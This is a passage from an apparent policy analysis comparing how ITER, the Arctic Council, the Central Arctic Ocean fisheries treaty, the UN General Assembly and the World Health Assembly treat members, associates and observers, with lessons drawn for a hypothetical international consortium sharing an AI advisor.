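The minister, Jitendra Singh, replied that ITER had no "sanctioned strength" for each country. About 22 Indians held regular staff posts, close to the number in the question. But Indian companies and public bodies had sent another 150 or so to work there as project associates, about 60% of ITER's total in that category. With a few others, roughly 180 Indians worked on the site. On the arrears, he listed India's payments by year, with none in 2017–18, but neither confirmed nor denied the amount owed.

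India had far more people gaining experience at ITER than the question implied, but most of them were not on the regular staff. Article 7 gives a member grounds to complain about its share of staff posts, but its nationals still have to apply for and win each one. India did much better with project associates, whom its own industry could put forward, and the minister credited this to "special encouragement" from the Department of Atomic Energy. A government that wanted its nationals inside an AI advisor consortium might get more from a right to second people, and the budget to do so, than from a general promise of a fair share of posts.

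Members have a firmer hold on contracts. Because most contributions come in kind, each government spends most of its share through its own agency, which can use the work to build up domestic industry. CERN, by contrast, collects money and then has to consider whether enough of it returns to each country. But ITER's central organisation also issues its own calls for tender, and the experience of Switzerland and the United Kingdom shows that firms can lose the right to bid when their country drops out.

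### Cooperation agreements

Article 19 allows ITER to sign agreements with non-party states and their institutions if the Council unanimously approves. ITER signed its first technical agreement with a non-member country in September 2016, almost nine years after the treaty took effect. The partner was the Australian Nuclear Science and Technology Organisation, which represents Australia's fusion researchers.

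Australian researchers had lobbied for closer involvement for decades, according to the ITER Organization's *Welcome Australia!* (2016). The agreement let them join research collaborations and contribute to the machine in "small but important areas", including measuring instruments, materials and superconductors. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's Director-General, called it a "new model of engagement". In an interview reported by dts Nachrichtenagentur, he called it a limited membership. He said that Australia would invest several million dollars a year to train its people at ITER and prepare for possible full membership, but Australia has not joined.

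Bigot also said that Iran had asked to become an associate member. The talks were frozen until US President Donald Trump's policy became clear. The United States could have vetoed any arrangement with Iran, whether accession or a cooperation agreement.

Kazakhstan signed a cooperation agreement with ITER in June 2017, after Australia had done so. Its National Nuclear Center exchanges experts with ITER and gives it access to a smaller tokamak, KTM, for testing materials. Engineers can replace the plates facing KTM's hot gas without letting air into the vessel, which makes repeated tests quicker (IFPiLM, *ITER signs cooperation agreement with Kazakhstan*).

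Canada was among the first four negotiating parties and bid for a role in ITER, but withdrew the bid in 2003 and left the project, according to World Nuclear News' *Canada agrees to participate in ITER fusion project*. When it signed a preliminary memorandum in 2018, the Canadian government explained that it was not a member because it did not contribute financially. A full cooperation agreement followed in October 2020 and covers the supply of tritium, which ITER needs, and the equipment to handle it. Canada still has no seat in the organization it helped to plan.

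Thailand's position is less clear. veerubulandshahari's blog post *who is participating* (2020), which reproduces ITER's membership page, mentions a 2018 cooperation agreement with the Thailand Institute of Nuclear Technology. The ITER Organization's *Status of Organization* lists the agreements with Australia, Kazakhstan and Canada but not one with Thailand. The Thai institute has since signed a memorandum with a Chinese fusion institute, at the IAEA's general conference in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China invites global partners to deepen fusion engineering cooperation toward practical applications*.

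These agreements let a country's specialists work with ITER on particular problems. They do not give the country a vote, a seat on the Council or the automatic licences that members receive. The partners' contributions, a test machine from Kazakhstan and tritium from Canada, are easier to identify than their gains. Researchers do gain experience and contacts, which may be all a small scientific community wants.

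### Entry through Euratom

A European country can take part more fully by joining the European side, without acceding to the ITER agreement itself. Article 21 extended the agreement to Switzerland from the start, because Switzerland was fully associated with Euratom's fusion programme. In practice, such countries take part through Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that manages Europe's contribution.

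A state can lose this route over a dispute that has little to do with fusion. Switzerland's participation lapsed after 2020 because talks on a new association agreement with the EU had failed. The two sides signed one in November 2025, and Switzerland rejoined Fusion for Energy in January 2026, after five years outside. According to the ITER Organization's *Switzerland rejoins ITER* (2025), Swiss nationals could then apply again for staff posts and internships, Swiss firms could bid for ITER's contracts, and Swiss institutions could sign agreements with the organisation.

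The United Kingdom has stayed out of ITER. It left the EU and Euratom in January 2020, but that December it signed an agreement with Euratom that was meant to keep it in ITER, and the ITER Organization announced that the "uncertainty is over". Disputes with the EU, notably over the Irish border, then held up British association with the Euratom programme (World Nuclear News, *UK and EU continue talks over Euratom*). In September 2023, the British government decided not to associate because it judged that its industry's long absence from the ITER programme "cannot be reversed". It announced a domestic fusion programme of up to £650 million instead (ITER Organization, *Post-Euratom UK "open" to collaboration with EU and ITER*, 2023).

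British ministers then considered an associate membership of ITER itself, according to Science|Business' *UK mulls associate membership of ITER fusion project after ditching full participation*. The ITER agreement has no such status, and all seven parties would have to ratify an amendment to create one. An agreement like Australia's would be simpler, but ITER lists none with the United Kingdom. ITER honours existing contracts with British companies and institutes but does not sign new ones. EU institutions have urged Britain to return from 2028, an official says in Kowatek's *UK spurns European invitation to join ITER nuclear fusion project*. The Brussels Times' report on the second EU–UK summit, *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*, mentions no deal on ITER.

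| | Full member | Switzerland, through Euratom | Cooperation partner, such as Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council seat, with papers and a right to speak | Yes | No seat of its own | No |
| Vote | Yes | Only Euratom votes | No |
| Staff posts | A claim to an adequate share | Nationals may apply | No general right |
| Contracts | Its own agency places most of them | Firms may bid | No general right to bid |
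| Use of ITER's technology | Licences under the annex | Through Euratom's membership | Only if the Council's rules and the owner allow it |
| How the status can end | The member withdraws | The agreement with the EU lapses | As the contract provides |

### The case for closure and its costs

A closed membership keeps responsibilities clear, because each major component has a member that must deliver it. The parts also depend on one another. The next section of the reactor core due for installation, for instance, is on the project's critical path, so any delay to it delays everything else. More suppliers would mean more possible sources of delay. But ITER has run late even with a small membership. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026) puts the total delay at about 18 years and the extra cost from technical faults at about €5 billion. The argument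 also applies only to states that would build essential parts, since a state that paid cash for a share of the results would not hold up the assembly.

A closed membership also protects technology. Companies may be more willing to bring valuable designs to a project if they know which seven parties can claim a licence, and some members would not share nuclear technology with a country such as Iran on any terms. This is a serious reason to screen applicants, but a weaker reason to have no associates at all, because the annex already separates public research from commercial use. The Council could offer associates a licence for research only.

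The strongest argument for closed membership is that each new member would add a veto. Seven parties already have to agree on the budget and the Director-General, and an eighth would make agreement harder. But a non-voting associate would add no veto, so the arguments for closed membership justify caution about new full members and do little to explain why ITER lacks a middle tier. A likelier reason is that the 2006 agreement didn't provide for one, and any member can now block the change.

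The ITER agreement gives the founders a great deal of security, because it lets a member leave but has no article on expulsion. CERN suspended Russia's observer status in 2022, but Russia is still a member of ITER, despite extensive EU sanctions. It supplies a large magnet coil and devices that heat the gas, according to Mitk.am's *Ինչու է Մոսկվան դեռևս դեր ունի Եվրոպայի ITER միաձուլման նախագծում* (2026). Keeping Russia as a member protects the project from losing parts that would be hard to replace, but it also ties the other members to a partner that some of them now regard as an adversary. The founders of an AI advisor consortium would also have to choose whether to allow expulsion, with more at stake, since a hostile member could go on using the advisor.

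ITER's closed membership has harmed outsiders mainly through delay. British companies that could not bid for three years turned to other work, and by 2023 their government no longer thought it worthwhile to return. ITER also lost easy access to one of the more experienced fusion communities in Europe. An associate tier open to the United Kingdom in its own right might have kept the two sides working together during the dispute over Brexit.

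Still, a state outside ITER has time and alternatives. The reactor has yet to produce any results, and Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire* (2026) counts 116 public and 66 private fusion projects worldwide. Britain planned new fusion agreements with the United States, an ITER member, in September 2026, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). dpa-AFX's *European Commission Presents EU Path To Accelerate Development Of Fusion Energy* reports that even the EU, which pays the largest share of ITER, now wants two pilot facilities of its own by the early 2030s. A state outside an AI advisor consortium could not safely wait so long, because its rivals would have the advisor's answers from the first day. Swiss physicists could survive five years without access, but the same gap might be far more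 damaging to a government.

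## The Arctic Council: observers who work but do not decide

Unlike ITER, the Arctic Council has admitted dozens of outsiders as observers and gives them technical work, but none can vote or become a member. Eight states with territory in the Arctic founded it in 1996 to cooperate on environmental protection and sustainable development. Countries as far away as Singapore have since asked to become observers because of the region's shipping routes, resources and effect on the world's climate.

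### Three ranks

The full members are Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. Their ministers meet every two years, and senior officials are supposed to meet at least twice a year. Six working groups carry out projects such as monitoring pollution or preparing for oil spills.

Decisions at every level need a consensus of the eight member states, and a member keeps its veto even when it is absent. Six members are enough to hold a meeting of ministers or senior officials, but under the rules of procedure of the Arctic Council (2013), any absent member must confirm the decisions in writing within 45 days. For working groups, an absent member has 30 days to object.

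Six organisations of Arctic Indigenous peoples are permanent participants, the rank below member. They have no vote, but the members must consult them fully. Observers rank third, and the 38 observers in 2024 included non-Arctic states, international organisations and non-governmental groups.

| | Arctic state | Permanent participant | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Can block any of them | Full consultation, no vote | No part |
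| Ministers' agenda | May propose items | May propose items | No right to propose |
| Papers | All | Includes those closed to observers | Unrestricted papers only |
| Speaking in working groups | First | First | Afterwards, if the chair allows |
| New projects | May propose | May propose | Only through one of the other two |

The permanent participants have no vote, but they can raise a subject, see the restricted papers and speak before the members decide. The members' heads of delegation may still meet privately without them. An AI advisor consortium could create a similar rank for the states its decisions affect most, whatever they can afford to pay.

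### Getting in and staying in

Disputes about observers predate the Council. During the founding negotiations in 1995 and 1996, officials from Denmark, Iceland and Norway feared that environmental groups would use observer seats to attack whaling, according to *China's Strategic Objectives in the Arctic Region* (2026), from NAADSN, a Canadian research network on Arctic defence. The officials evidently thought that observers could cause trouble without a vote.

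In 2011, as more states applied, the ministers agreed on seven criteria for admission, which are now part of the rules. An applicant should support the Council's objectives and recognise the Arctic states' sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction in the region. It should also accept that existing law, notably the law of the sea, is a solid basis for managing the Arctic Ocean. It should respect Indigenous peoples' culture and interests, and be willing and able to help their organisations financially. Finally, it should have relevant expertise and a demonstrated ability to support the Council's work.

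The Arctic Council requires observers to recognize the sovereignty of the eight Arctic states. This adds little legally, because states already have to respect each other's sovereignty under international law. Politically, though, it obliges an applicant to accept in advance that the eight govern the region and it does not. A consortium could similarly require observers to acknowledge its ownership of the AI advisor. A government that objected mainly to a few states owning such a system might decide that a seat was not worth that concession.

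The ministers admitted China, India, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as observers at Kiruna, Sweden, in May 2013. The Arctic Institute's *New Observers Queuing Up* (2015) describes hours of exhausting deliberation and quotes the Norwegian foreign minister's warning to the newcomers that "there is no such thing as a free lunch". The practical change was smaller than the long debate suggests. China had attended meetings of senior officials since 2007 and Japan since 2009, according to Ivanova's *Actor participation in the Arctic Council, 1998–2025* (2026). Admission gave them a standing invitation, which remains valid unless the senior officials decide otherwise.

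The European Union has never obtained even observer status. The Council deferred its application in 2009, 2011 and 2013. Canada objected to the EU's ban on commercial seal products, and by the time they had settled that dispute, the EU's sanctions over Ukraine had given Russia a reason to object. Because admission requires consensus, each member could use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute. The EU has still attended most meetings as an "ad hoc" observer, so exclusion has reduced its standing more than its access.

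The rules also make observer status easy to withdraw. It lasts only as long as all eight ministers agree, so one member can in principle end it. The Council must suspend an observer whose activities conflict with its founding declaration or its rules. Every four years, observers should confirm that they are still interested, and the members receive a list of what each has done. In practice this review had been lenient. By April 2015 the Council had never revoked an observer's status, although the Arctic Institute complained that several observers existed only on paper.

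### In the meeting room

The Arctic Council's *Observer Manual for Subsidiary Bodies* (2013) sets out how observers take part in the working groups. The chair should send them an invitation and the final agenda at least 30 days before a meeting. They receive the same papers as members, except those marked restricted. Members and permanent participants sit at the main table, and observers sit beside it.

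Observers may submit documents and written statements, and may speak at the chair's discretion after the members and permanent participants have spoken. This order matters because the Council works by consensus, and the members may already have agreed by the time an observer speaks. At ministerial meetings, observers may submit only written statements.

An observer that wants to start a project must persuade an Arctic state or a permanent participant to propose it. Observers together may not give a project more money than the Arctic states do, unless the senior officials make an exception. If the Arctic states put €300,000 into a study of ship emissions, for example, China, Japan and every other observer could add at most €300,000 between them.

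The cap stops rich outsiders from taking over the research programme by paying for it. It can also keep a useful project small if the members will not spend more. CERN, by contrast, accepts large payments from India, which has no vote there. A consortium that feared dependence on non-voting contributors could adopt the Council's cap, but it would have to raise more of the money itself.

Observers pay their own travel costs, and neither the rules nor the manual gives them any claim to staff posts or contracts. They get information, contacts and a chance to contribute.

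### How often observers turn up

In *The Politics of Arctic International Cooperation* (2017), the political scientist Sebastian Knecht built a dataset of attendance at the Council's main meetings from 1998 to 2015 to find out how far observers use these rights. He reasoned that a delegation has to be present before it can influence anything. He found that the political excitement over admitting observers was out of proportion to their attendance.

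Knecht had already noted, in his article for the Arctic Institute, that observers tended to go to the meetings of ministers and senior officials, where they could have a say only in corridors and coffee breaks. Many seldom went to the working groups, where they could contribute. His example was the group that monitors pollution, and he cautioned that it might not be typical of the other five.

Observer states differ a good deal in how active they are in the working groups. *Exploring Different Levels of Stakeholder Activity in International Institutions* (Knecht, 2017) compares three of them and calls Germany a "late bloomer", the Netherlands a "regular visitor" and South Korea an "overachiever". South Korea had been an observer only since 2013, so long service does not explain its high level of activity.

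Ivanova has extended the record to 2025. Her dataset covers 171 meetings: 14 of ministers, 45 of senior officials, 94 of three working groups and 18 of task forces. It marks each participant as present or absent and, where possible, counts its delegates. It also includes outsiders who attended before they had formal status, whom Knecht's data left out. Where reports are missing, Ivanova relied on minutes, which show only who spoke, so observers who were silent at those meetings look the same as those who were absent.

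Tsaritova, in *Non-state observers in the Arctic Council*, looked more closely at 16 organisations that attended the marine environment working group (PAME) between 2016 and 2021. Five came only once. For some of the 16, the table compares attendance at PAME with attendance at senior officials' meetings over the same years.

| Observer | PAME, 11 meetings with attendance data | Senior officials, 12 meetings |
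|---|---|---|
| World Wide Fund for Nature (WWF) | 11 | 12 |
| Circumpolar Conservation Union | 10 | 12 |
| UN Environment Programme | 9 | 12 |
| International Arctic Science Committee | 5 | 12 |
| University of the Arctic | 2 | 12 |
| Nordic Council of Ministers | 1 | 11 |
| Nordic Environment Finance Corporation | 1 | 10 |

These figures fit Knecht's description, but they come from one working group, and the two Nordic bodies at the bottom do not specialise in the sea. They are also not direct evidence about states, which can take their concerns to Arctic governments in bilateral talks. Cost partly explains some organisations' low attendance. One small environmental group asked for more online meetings so it could attend more often, and another body said no current project would pay for it to follow the Council. Poor states with a seat at an AI advisor consortium could have the same difficulty,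 and the consortium might have to pay for their experts if it wanted to hear from them.

In October 2015 the Council's senior officials added a section to the manual. *Procedural reform at the Arctic Council* (Knecht 2016) describes this section as a framework for strengthening observers' participation and commitment.

### Influence on science and influence on decisions

Observers have contributed to the Council's scientific work. In November 2013, six months after its admission, Singapore asked to join a meeting on emergency preparedness to share its experience of an oil spill, and the working group agreed. Other observers supply data on ships, birds or pollutants that the Arctic states could not easily collect alone.

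The most important example concerns mercury. In 2000 the Arctic ministers called on the UN Environment Programme, an observer since 1998, to begin a global mercury assessment. The programme worked with the Council's pollution monitors on joint reports about the harm to Arctic people and wildlife. These reports informed the negotiations that led to the Minamata Convention, the 2013 treaty on mercury. The observer played a major role, but it acted at the members' request.

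Few observers run projects of their own. Polar Connection's *Trends Among the Arctic Council Observers, 2015-2017* found only one that led any, the Nordic Environment Finance Corporation, and considered it an extension of the Nordic members. By 2020, nine observers reported leading or sponsoring a project, but only three states had ever done so: Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Most of these projects involved monitoring or sharing information.

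There is much less evidence that observers change decisions. Tsaritova cites a study by Wehrmann, who followed WWF and the Circumpolar Conservation Union through a working group and a task force on oil pollution. Both groups had some influence on the agenda and on policy drafting, to varying degrees. But when PAME's observers discussed how to participate more effectively, in a project that reported in 2020, they asked for more transparency so that they could see whether their recommendations entered into decisions, which suggests that their influence was not obvious to them.

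Observers' projects rarely conflict with the aims of the Arctic states, but this is weak evidence that observers agree with those states. An observer's proposal needs a sponsor among the members or permanent participants, and new projects usually need the consent of all eight members. An idea the members disliked would probably never become a project, so the record of projects cannot show how many such ideas there were.

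Chater (2016), in *Explaining Non-Arctic States in the Arctic Council*, concluded that observers are weak actors in the Council, but that states and organisations still want the status. It requires little of them and lets them meet Arctic policy-makers outside the formal sessions. Some governments also have practical reasons to follow Arctic science. Heggelund, in *China's role on the Arctic Council*, explains that Chinese researchers study how Arctic warming may alter rainfall and extreme weather in China, which could affect its farming.

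It is less certain whether this is enough for a great power. Stephen and Stephen (2020), in *The Integration of Emerging Powers into Club Institutions*, studied how China gained its seat and found it unclear whether observer status had satisfied China. Nicholas Olczak, in research summarised in Stockholm University's *New study explores the US and China's influence on the Arctic Council's work*, found that over a decade both China and the United States shifted between supporting and undermining the Council, according to their political priorities. Since the United States is a full member with a veto, China's lack of a vote is unlikely to be the main reason for its changes of attitude.

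### The fisheries agreement: outsiders as full parties

Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman record in *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement* that the five Arctic coastal states (Canada, Denmark, Norway, Russia and the United States) signed a treaty with China, Iceland, Japan, South Korea and the EU in October 2018 to prevent unregulated fishing in the middle of the Arctic Ocean. Instead of offering the other five observer seats, the coastal states negotiated the treaty with them, and all ten signed as parties.

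The parties to the treaty promised not to let their vessels fish commercially in the high-seas part of the central Arctic Ocean until scientists know enough about its ecosystem to judge whether fishing would be sustainable. The treaty took effect in June 2021. According to Arctic Portal's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean*, it lasts up to sixteen years, and the parties can renew it for five years at a time.

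The obvious explanation is that the coastal states needed the others' consent. No state owns the high seas, and any state's ships may in general fish there. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so if the five had banned only their own vessels, Chinese or Korean trawlers could have taken the fish they left. The members of the Arctic Council, by contrast, can finish a report on bird migration without China's approval.

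This explanation implies that the coastal states would invite whoever could send a fleet, whatever their rank in the Council. The list of parties fits that fairly well:

- China, Japan and South Korea, which have distant-water fleets, became parties. India and Singapore, which joined the Council as observers on the same day, did not.
- The EU, which makes fisheries policy for its member states, became a party although it had never obtained formal observer status.
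- Finland and Sweden can veto any decision of the Council, but take part in the fisheries agreement only through the EU.

The need for consent explains the choice of these outsiders better than two alternatives do, though one treaty with ten parties is limited evidence. The coastal states may have been rewarding scientific help. That would fit South Korea's record in the working groups, but it would also have favoured observers with long polar research records, whether or not they fished. Equality may also have been easy to grant because there was no catch to divide and nobody had to give up an existing business. Ice had made fishing in these waters impossible until recently, according to the preamble in the text published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. This probably made agreement easier for everyone, but it does not explain why these particular outsiders took part.

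For an AI advisor consortium, the distinction is between sharing a benefit and agreeing on a restraint. The members could ration the advisor's answers on their own, but a ban on using such systems to design biological weapons would need the signature of every state able to build an advisor. Those states could reasonably demand a full part in the negotiations. A state with no prospect of building an advisor would lack that leverage, just as India and Singapore had little to contribute to a ban on fishing.

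### After Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members stopped taking part in the Council, which Russia was then chairing. They later resumed limited work without Russia. The consensus rule made a full restart difficult because Russia was still a member and could block any decision in the Council's name.

Observers lost much of their access through no fault of their own. Ivanova's dataset contains no meetings of senior officials after 2021, and these had been among the meetings observers attended most. No observer had any part in the decision to stop or resume meetings. A state with an observer seat at an AI advisor consortium would run the same risk, since a dispute among the owners could end access for everyone else.

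Some observers also had to decide how to deal with a divided membership. ArcticToday's *China will not recognize an Arctic Council without Russia, envoy says* reports that a Chinese envoy distinguished the Arctic Council under Russia's chairmanship from the work of the other seven members. But when a former Icelandic president asked whether China would cooperate with all eight, the envoy said it would work with either side when there was an opportunity. Although China had no vote on whether Russia stayed, it could refuse to recognize a council without Russia.

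Norway took over the chair in May 2023 and concentrated on the working groups, because the usual meetings of ministers and senior officials were still impossible. Its stated aim, in Pathways (2025), was to preserve the Council with all eight states and all six permanent participants. The focus on working groups favoured observers that had come for technical work over those that had come mainly to meet senior officials. The WMO, the United Nations weather agency and an observer since 2017, continued to work with the Council through its expert panel on polar and mountain regions.

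Formal meetings have become less frequent, and some business has moved to conferences and bilateral talks, where an observer's rank matters less. Denmark, which succeeded Norway as chair, has promised more collaboration with observer states, according to slides from the University of Groningen (2025). It wants their help in bringing Arctic concerns into the UN climate negotiations, where they have their own votes.

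## Observer seats at the United Nations and the World Health Assembly

The Arctic Council's observers had fewer meetings to attend after 2022 because of a dispute among the members, but their formal status did not change. The status of two observers in the United Nations system has changed, in opposite directions. The General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, has expanded Palestine's rights until they resemble a member's in almost everything except voting. The World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), admitted Taiwan as an observer for eight consecutive years but has not admitted it since.

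### How Palestine's seat grew

The UN General Assembly made the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) an observer in 1974. In 1988, after the Palestine National Council proclaimed a state, the Assembly began using the name "Palestine" in place of "PLO". *Status of Palestine in the United Nations* (2012), a resolution passed by 138 votes to 9 with 41 abstentions, made Palestine a "non-member observer State". Tanzania voted in favour but told the Assembly that the new status "still falls short" of full membership.

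Full membership requires a recommendation from the Security Council, where five permanent members each have a veto. On 18 April 2024, 12 of the Council's 15 members supported a recommendation for Palestine, but the United States vetoed it. Massoud (2026) reports in *Palestinian UN envoy withdraws bid for General Assembly presidency* that Washington argued Palestine did not yet meet the criteria for statehood.

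Three weeks later the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, responded with resolution ES-10/23, *Admission of new Members to the United Nations* (2024). The Assembly declared Palestine qualified for membership and asked the Security Council to reconsider. It also gave Palestine a list of additional rights, "on an exceptional basis and without setting a precedent", starting with the session that opened in September 2024.

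The European Union had obtained a shorter list of participation rights in 2011, through the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011). The resolution passed by 180 votes to none, with Syria and Zimbabwe abstaining, according to a UN press release. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, called it a "major breakthrough" in a forum still devoted to national sovereignty. But the EU's representatives remained quite dependent on its member states. They may present only positions those states have agreed, and their proposals go to a vote only if a UN member asks for one.

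| Matter | European Union, from 2011 | Palestine, from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Seating | Among the observers | Among member states, in alphabetical order |
| Speaking | Among the representatives of major groups | Among the first on Palestinian issues, otherwise in the order in which it asks |
| Speaking for a group | For the EU and its member states | For a group of states, including replies and explanations of their votes |
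| Proposals and amendments | Orally only | Orally or in writing, for itself or for a group |
| Co-sponsoring others' proposals | No | Yes |
| Procedural motions | None listed | Yes, including requests for a vote and challenges to the presiding officer |
| Agenda | No right listed | May propose items |
| Offices in the Assembly | No candidates | President, Vice-President and officers of the Main Committees |
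| UN conferences | The same rights as in the Assembly | Full participation, usually with a vote |
| Vote in the Assembly | No | No |
| Election to UN organs | No candidates | No candidates |

Secretary-General António Guterres explained how these rights would work in the UN's *Implementation of General Assembly resolution ES-10/23* (2024). Palestine can circulate a draft resolution, demand a vote on it, appeal a ruling by the chair and move to close the debate. India, a paying associate member of CERN, cannot even propose an amendment there. The main gap in Palestine's agenda rights concerns special sessions. Only the Security Council or a majority of UN members can have one called, so Palestine would need a member to include its item in the request.

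Palestine can also vote at UN conferences that are open to all member states. Guterres based this partly on existing practice, since Palestine's membership of several of the UN's specialised agencies had already given it full rights, including a vote, in a UN forum on sustainable development. The right to vote at conferences may be especially useful because states often negotiate binding treaties there, whereas most General Assembly resolutions only make recommendations. But Palestine has no vote when the Assembly approves the UN's budget or elects the Security Council's ten non-permanent members, and it cannot stand for a seat on the Council.

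### The host country's power

Palestine soon tried to use its new right to hold office. In March 2025 the 22 states of the Arab Group nominated its UN ambassador, Riyad Mansour, for the Assembly's presidency in 2026–27. The presidency is largely ceremonial, but no non-member had ever held it. *PA drops UN General Assembly presidency bid under pressure*, from the pro-Israel news service JNS, points out that the 2024 resolution did not explicitly mention the presidency. Guterres interpreted "officers in the plenary" to include the president. Israel's ambassador called the candidacy an attempt to raise the Palestinian delegation's status "through the back door".

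Mansour withdrew in February 2026, citing "prevailing conditions in Palestine". Massoud's sources said that the United States and Israel had pressured the Arab Group. In May he also gave up a bid for a vice-presidency. Two days earlier, the US State Department had told its embassy in Jerusalem to warn Palestinian officials that their UN delegation could lose its visas if he went ahead, according to NPR's *Palestinians drop bid for a senior U.N. role after U.S. pressure* (2026). Lebanon's ambassador took his place.

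The United States could limit Palestinian participation without overturning the 2024 resolution, because it controls entry to the country where the General Assembly meets. Under a 1947 agreement it must generally admit foreign diplomats to UN headquarters, but it claims it can refuse entry on grounds of security, extremism and foreign policy. In 2025 it denied or revoked the visas of President Mahmoud Abbas and about 80 other Palestinians, though it left the permanent delegation's visas in place. It extended the ban in September 2026, according to Reuters' *UN allows Palestinian president to again speak via video*.

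The Assembly partly worked around the ban in 2025 by voting 145 to 5, with 6 abstentions, to let Abbas address the annual gathering of world leaders by video. It did so again on 17 September 2026, by 152 votes to 3 with 4 abstentions, and called on Washington to reverse the ban immediately (Gulf Times' *UN General Assembly votes in favor of allowing Palestinian participation* (2026) gives both results). Only the United States, Israel and Paraguay voted against in 2026. Palestine had submitted the text itself, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN approves Abbas video address after US visa refusal*, so it used its new right to submit proposals to limit the damage to another of its new rights.

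Abbas's recorded speech went out a week later. In it, he accused the United States of breaching its duties as host, al-Mughrabi and Sawafta (2026) reported in *Abbas pledges first Palestinian parliamentary vote in 20 years as doubts mount*. A video is a poor substitute for the private meetings that bring many leaders to New York. The country that hosted an AI advisor's data centre would have similar power over outsiders, whatever the consortium's founding agreement promised them.

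### Taiwan's eight invitations

Taiwan's difficulty goes back to 1971, when General Assembly Resolution 2758 gave China's seat to the People's Republic and expelled "the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", whose government had retreated to Taiwan. The World Health Assembly passed an equivalent, Resolution 25.1, the following year. In *The Distortion of UN Resolution 2758 to Limit Taiwan’s Access*, Drun and Glaser (2022) stress that neither text mentions Taiwan or settles its status. Beijing maintains that both confirm its "One China" principle, under which Taiwan is part of the People's Republic.

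The SARS epidemic of 2003 made access to WHO more urgent for Taiwan and increased foreign support for Taiwan's access. But in 2005, WHO's secretariat signed a memorandum with China's health ministry on how to deal with Taiwan. The memorandum, which became known through leaked documents, required WHO to send its communications with Taiwan through Chinese representatives. According to Drun and Glaser, it also gave Beijing a veto over when Taiwanese experts could attend technical meetings.

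Relations between Taiwan and China improved after Taiwan elected Ma Ying-jeou as president in 2008. His party accepted the "1992 Consensus", a tacit understanding that there is one China, which each side defines in its own way. From 2009 to 2016, WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, invited Taiwan each year to observe the Assembly under the name "Chinese Taipei". Taiwan could send a representative to speak but could not vote.

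The arrangement ended soon after Tsai Ing-wen won Taiwan's presidential election in January 2016. That year's invitation arrived late and referred for the first time to the One China principle. Commentators in China took this as a warning that the invitations would stop unless Tsai accepted the 1992 Consensus. She promised to preserve the status quo but did not accept it, and no invitation came in 2017.

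Taiwan's change of government, and China's reaction to it, explain the end of Taiwan's invitations to the Assembly much better than the change of Director-General at WHO. *Swelling Bloc Of WHO Member States Proposes Invitation To Taiwan* (Fletcher, 2020) mentions speculation about a link with the election of Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, who succeeded Chan with China's support. But Chan had invited Taiwan eight times, and Health Policy Watch notes that she was still in office for the 2017 Assembly and did not invite Taiwan to it.

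### Who may send the letter

The legal basis of the invitations became the subject of a public dispute in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called on Tedros to invite Taiwan, "as he has the power to do". WHO's principal legal officer, Steven Solomon, replied that directors-general invite an observer only when member states clearly support it, which gives them "a mandate". According to The Hill, he said that "divergent views" among the members now ruled out an invitation. He explained that in the earlier years all of them had supported a diplomatic solution.

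The legal scholar Yu-Jie Chen (2020), in *Taiwan and the World Health Assembly*, disagreed, arguing that Rule 3 of the Assembly's rules of procedure and the precedent of Chan's invitations plainly gave Tedros discretion. Taiwan's foreign ministry argued that an invitation could come through either a resolution of the Assembly or a letter from the Director-General (Tang and Lim (2020), in *Taiwan decries WHO’s statement of ‘no mandate’ for invitation*).

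Chen addressed whether the Director-General has the power to invite observers, while Solomon mainly addressed when a Director-General should use it. Solomon's standard protects the Director-General, but it also lets any determined member keep an observer out. Even on Chen's reading, Taiwan had no right to an invitation, and the Director-General could choose whether to send one.

The other route requires support in the Assembly, and Taiwan has too little of it. By 11 May 2020, thirteen small or middle-sized states had sponsored a proposal to invite Taiwan. A week later the Assembly agreed unanimously to postpone the discussion to concentrate on the pandemic (Taipei Times (2020)).

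In May 2026 Taiwan missed the World Health Assembly for the tenth year running, after its allies again failed to get a proposal for its participation onto the agenda. Palau and Paraguay spoke for adding the proposal, China and Pakistan spoke against, and the Assembly's president left it off, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ally proposal fails, keeping Taiwan out of WHA*. Lin Chia-lung became the first Taiwanese foreign minister to travel to Geneva during the Assembly, but he could not take part (Brasil 247's *Assembleia Mundial da Saúde rejeita proposta sobre Taiwan pela 10ª vez*).

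In September, 胡 (2026) reported in *中國阻台參與WHA替友邦「寫好論述」* that a Taiwanese weekly had published what looked like internal Chinese diplomatic papers. If the papers are genuine, China began organising its supporters for this debate weeks before the Assembly opened.

### What Taiwan says it has lost

Taiwan made its best-known complaint at the start of the pandemic. It claimed that, because Taiwan was not a member and could not attend formal meetings, WHO had ignored its early warnings that the virus spread from person to person. WHO replied that member states, not its staff, decide who attends. At the 2026 Assembly, Palau's health minister argued more broadly that excluding Taiwan weakens disease monitoring and delays information sharing.

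China rejects this. Its ambassador, Jia Guide, called the idea of a gap in the world's defences against epidemics "sheer nonsense" and said that Beijing had made "proper arrangements" for Taiwan to join WHO's technical activities (Xinhua's *World Health Assembly rejects Taiwan-related proposal for 10th consecutive year*). Gian Luca Burci, formerly WHO's chief legal counsel, gives China's case limited support. He told Health Policy Watch that information still passes through informal channels and that most other UN organisations have no contact with Taiwan.

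Palau's claim about delay is plausible, since the 2005 memorandum put an intermediary with its own political interests between WHO and Taiwan's doctors. It is much harder to establish how long the delays are or whether they have caused deaths. China's "proper arrangements" also depend on Taiwan accepting the One China principle, which its current government will not do.

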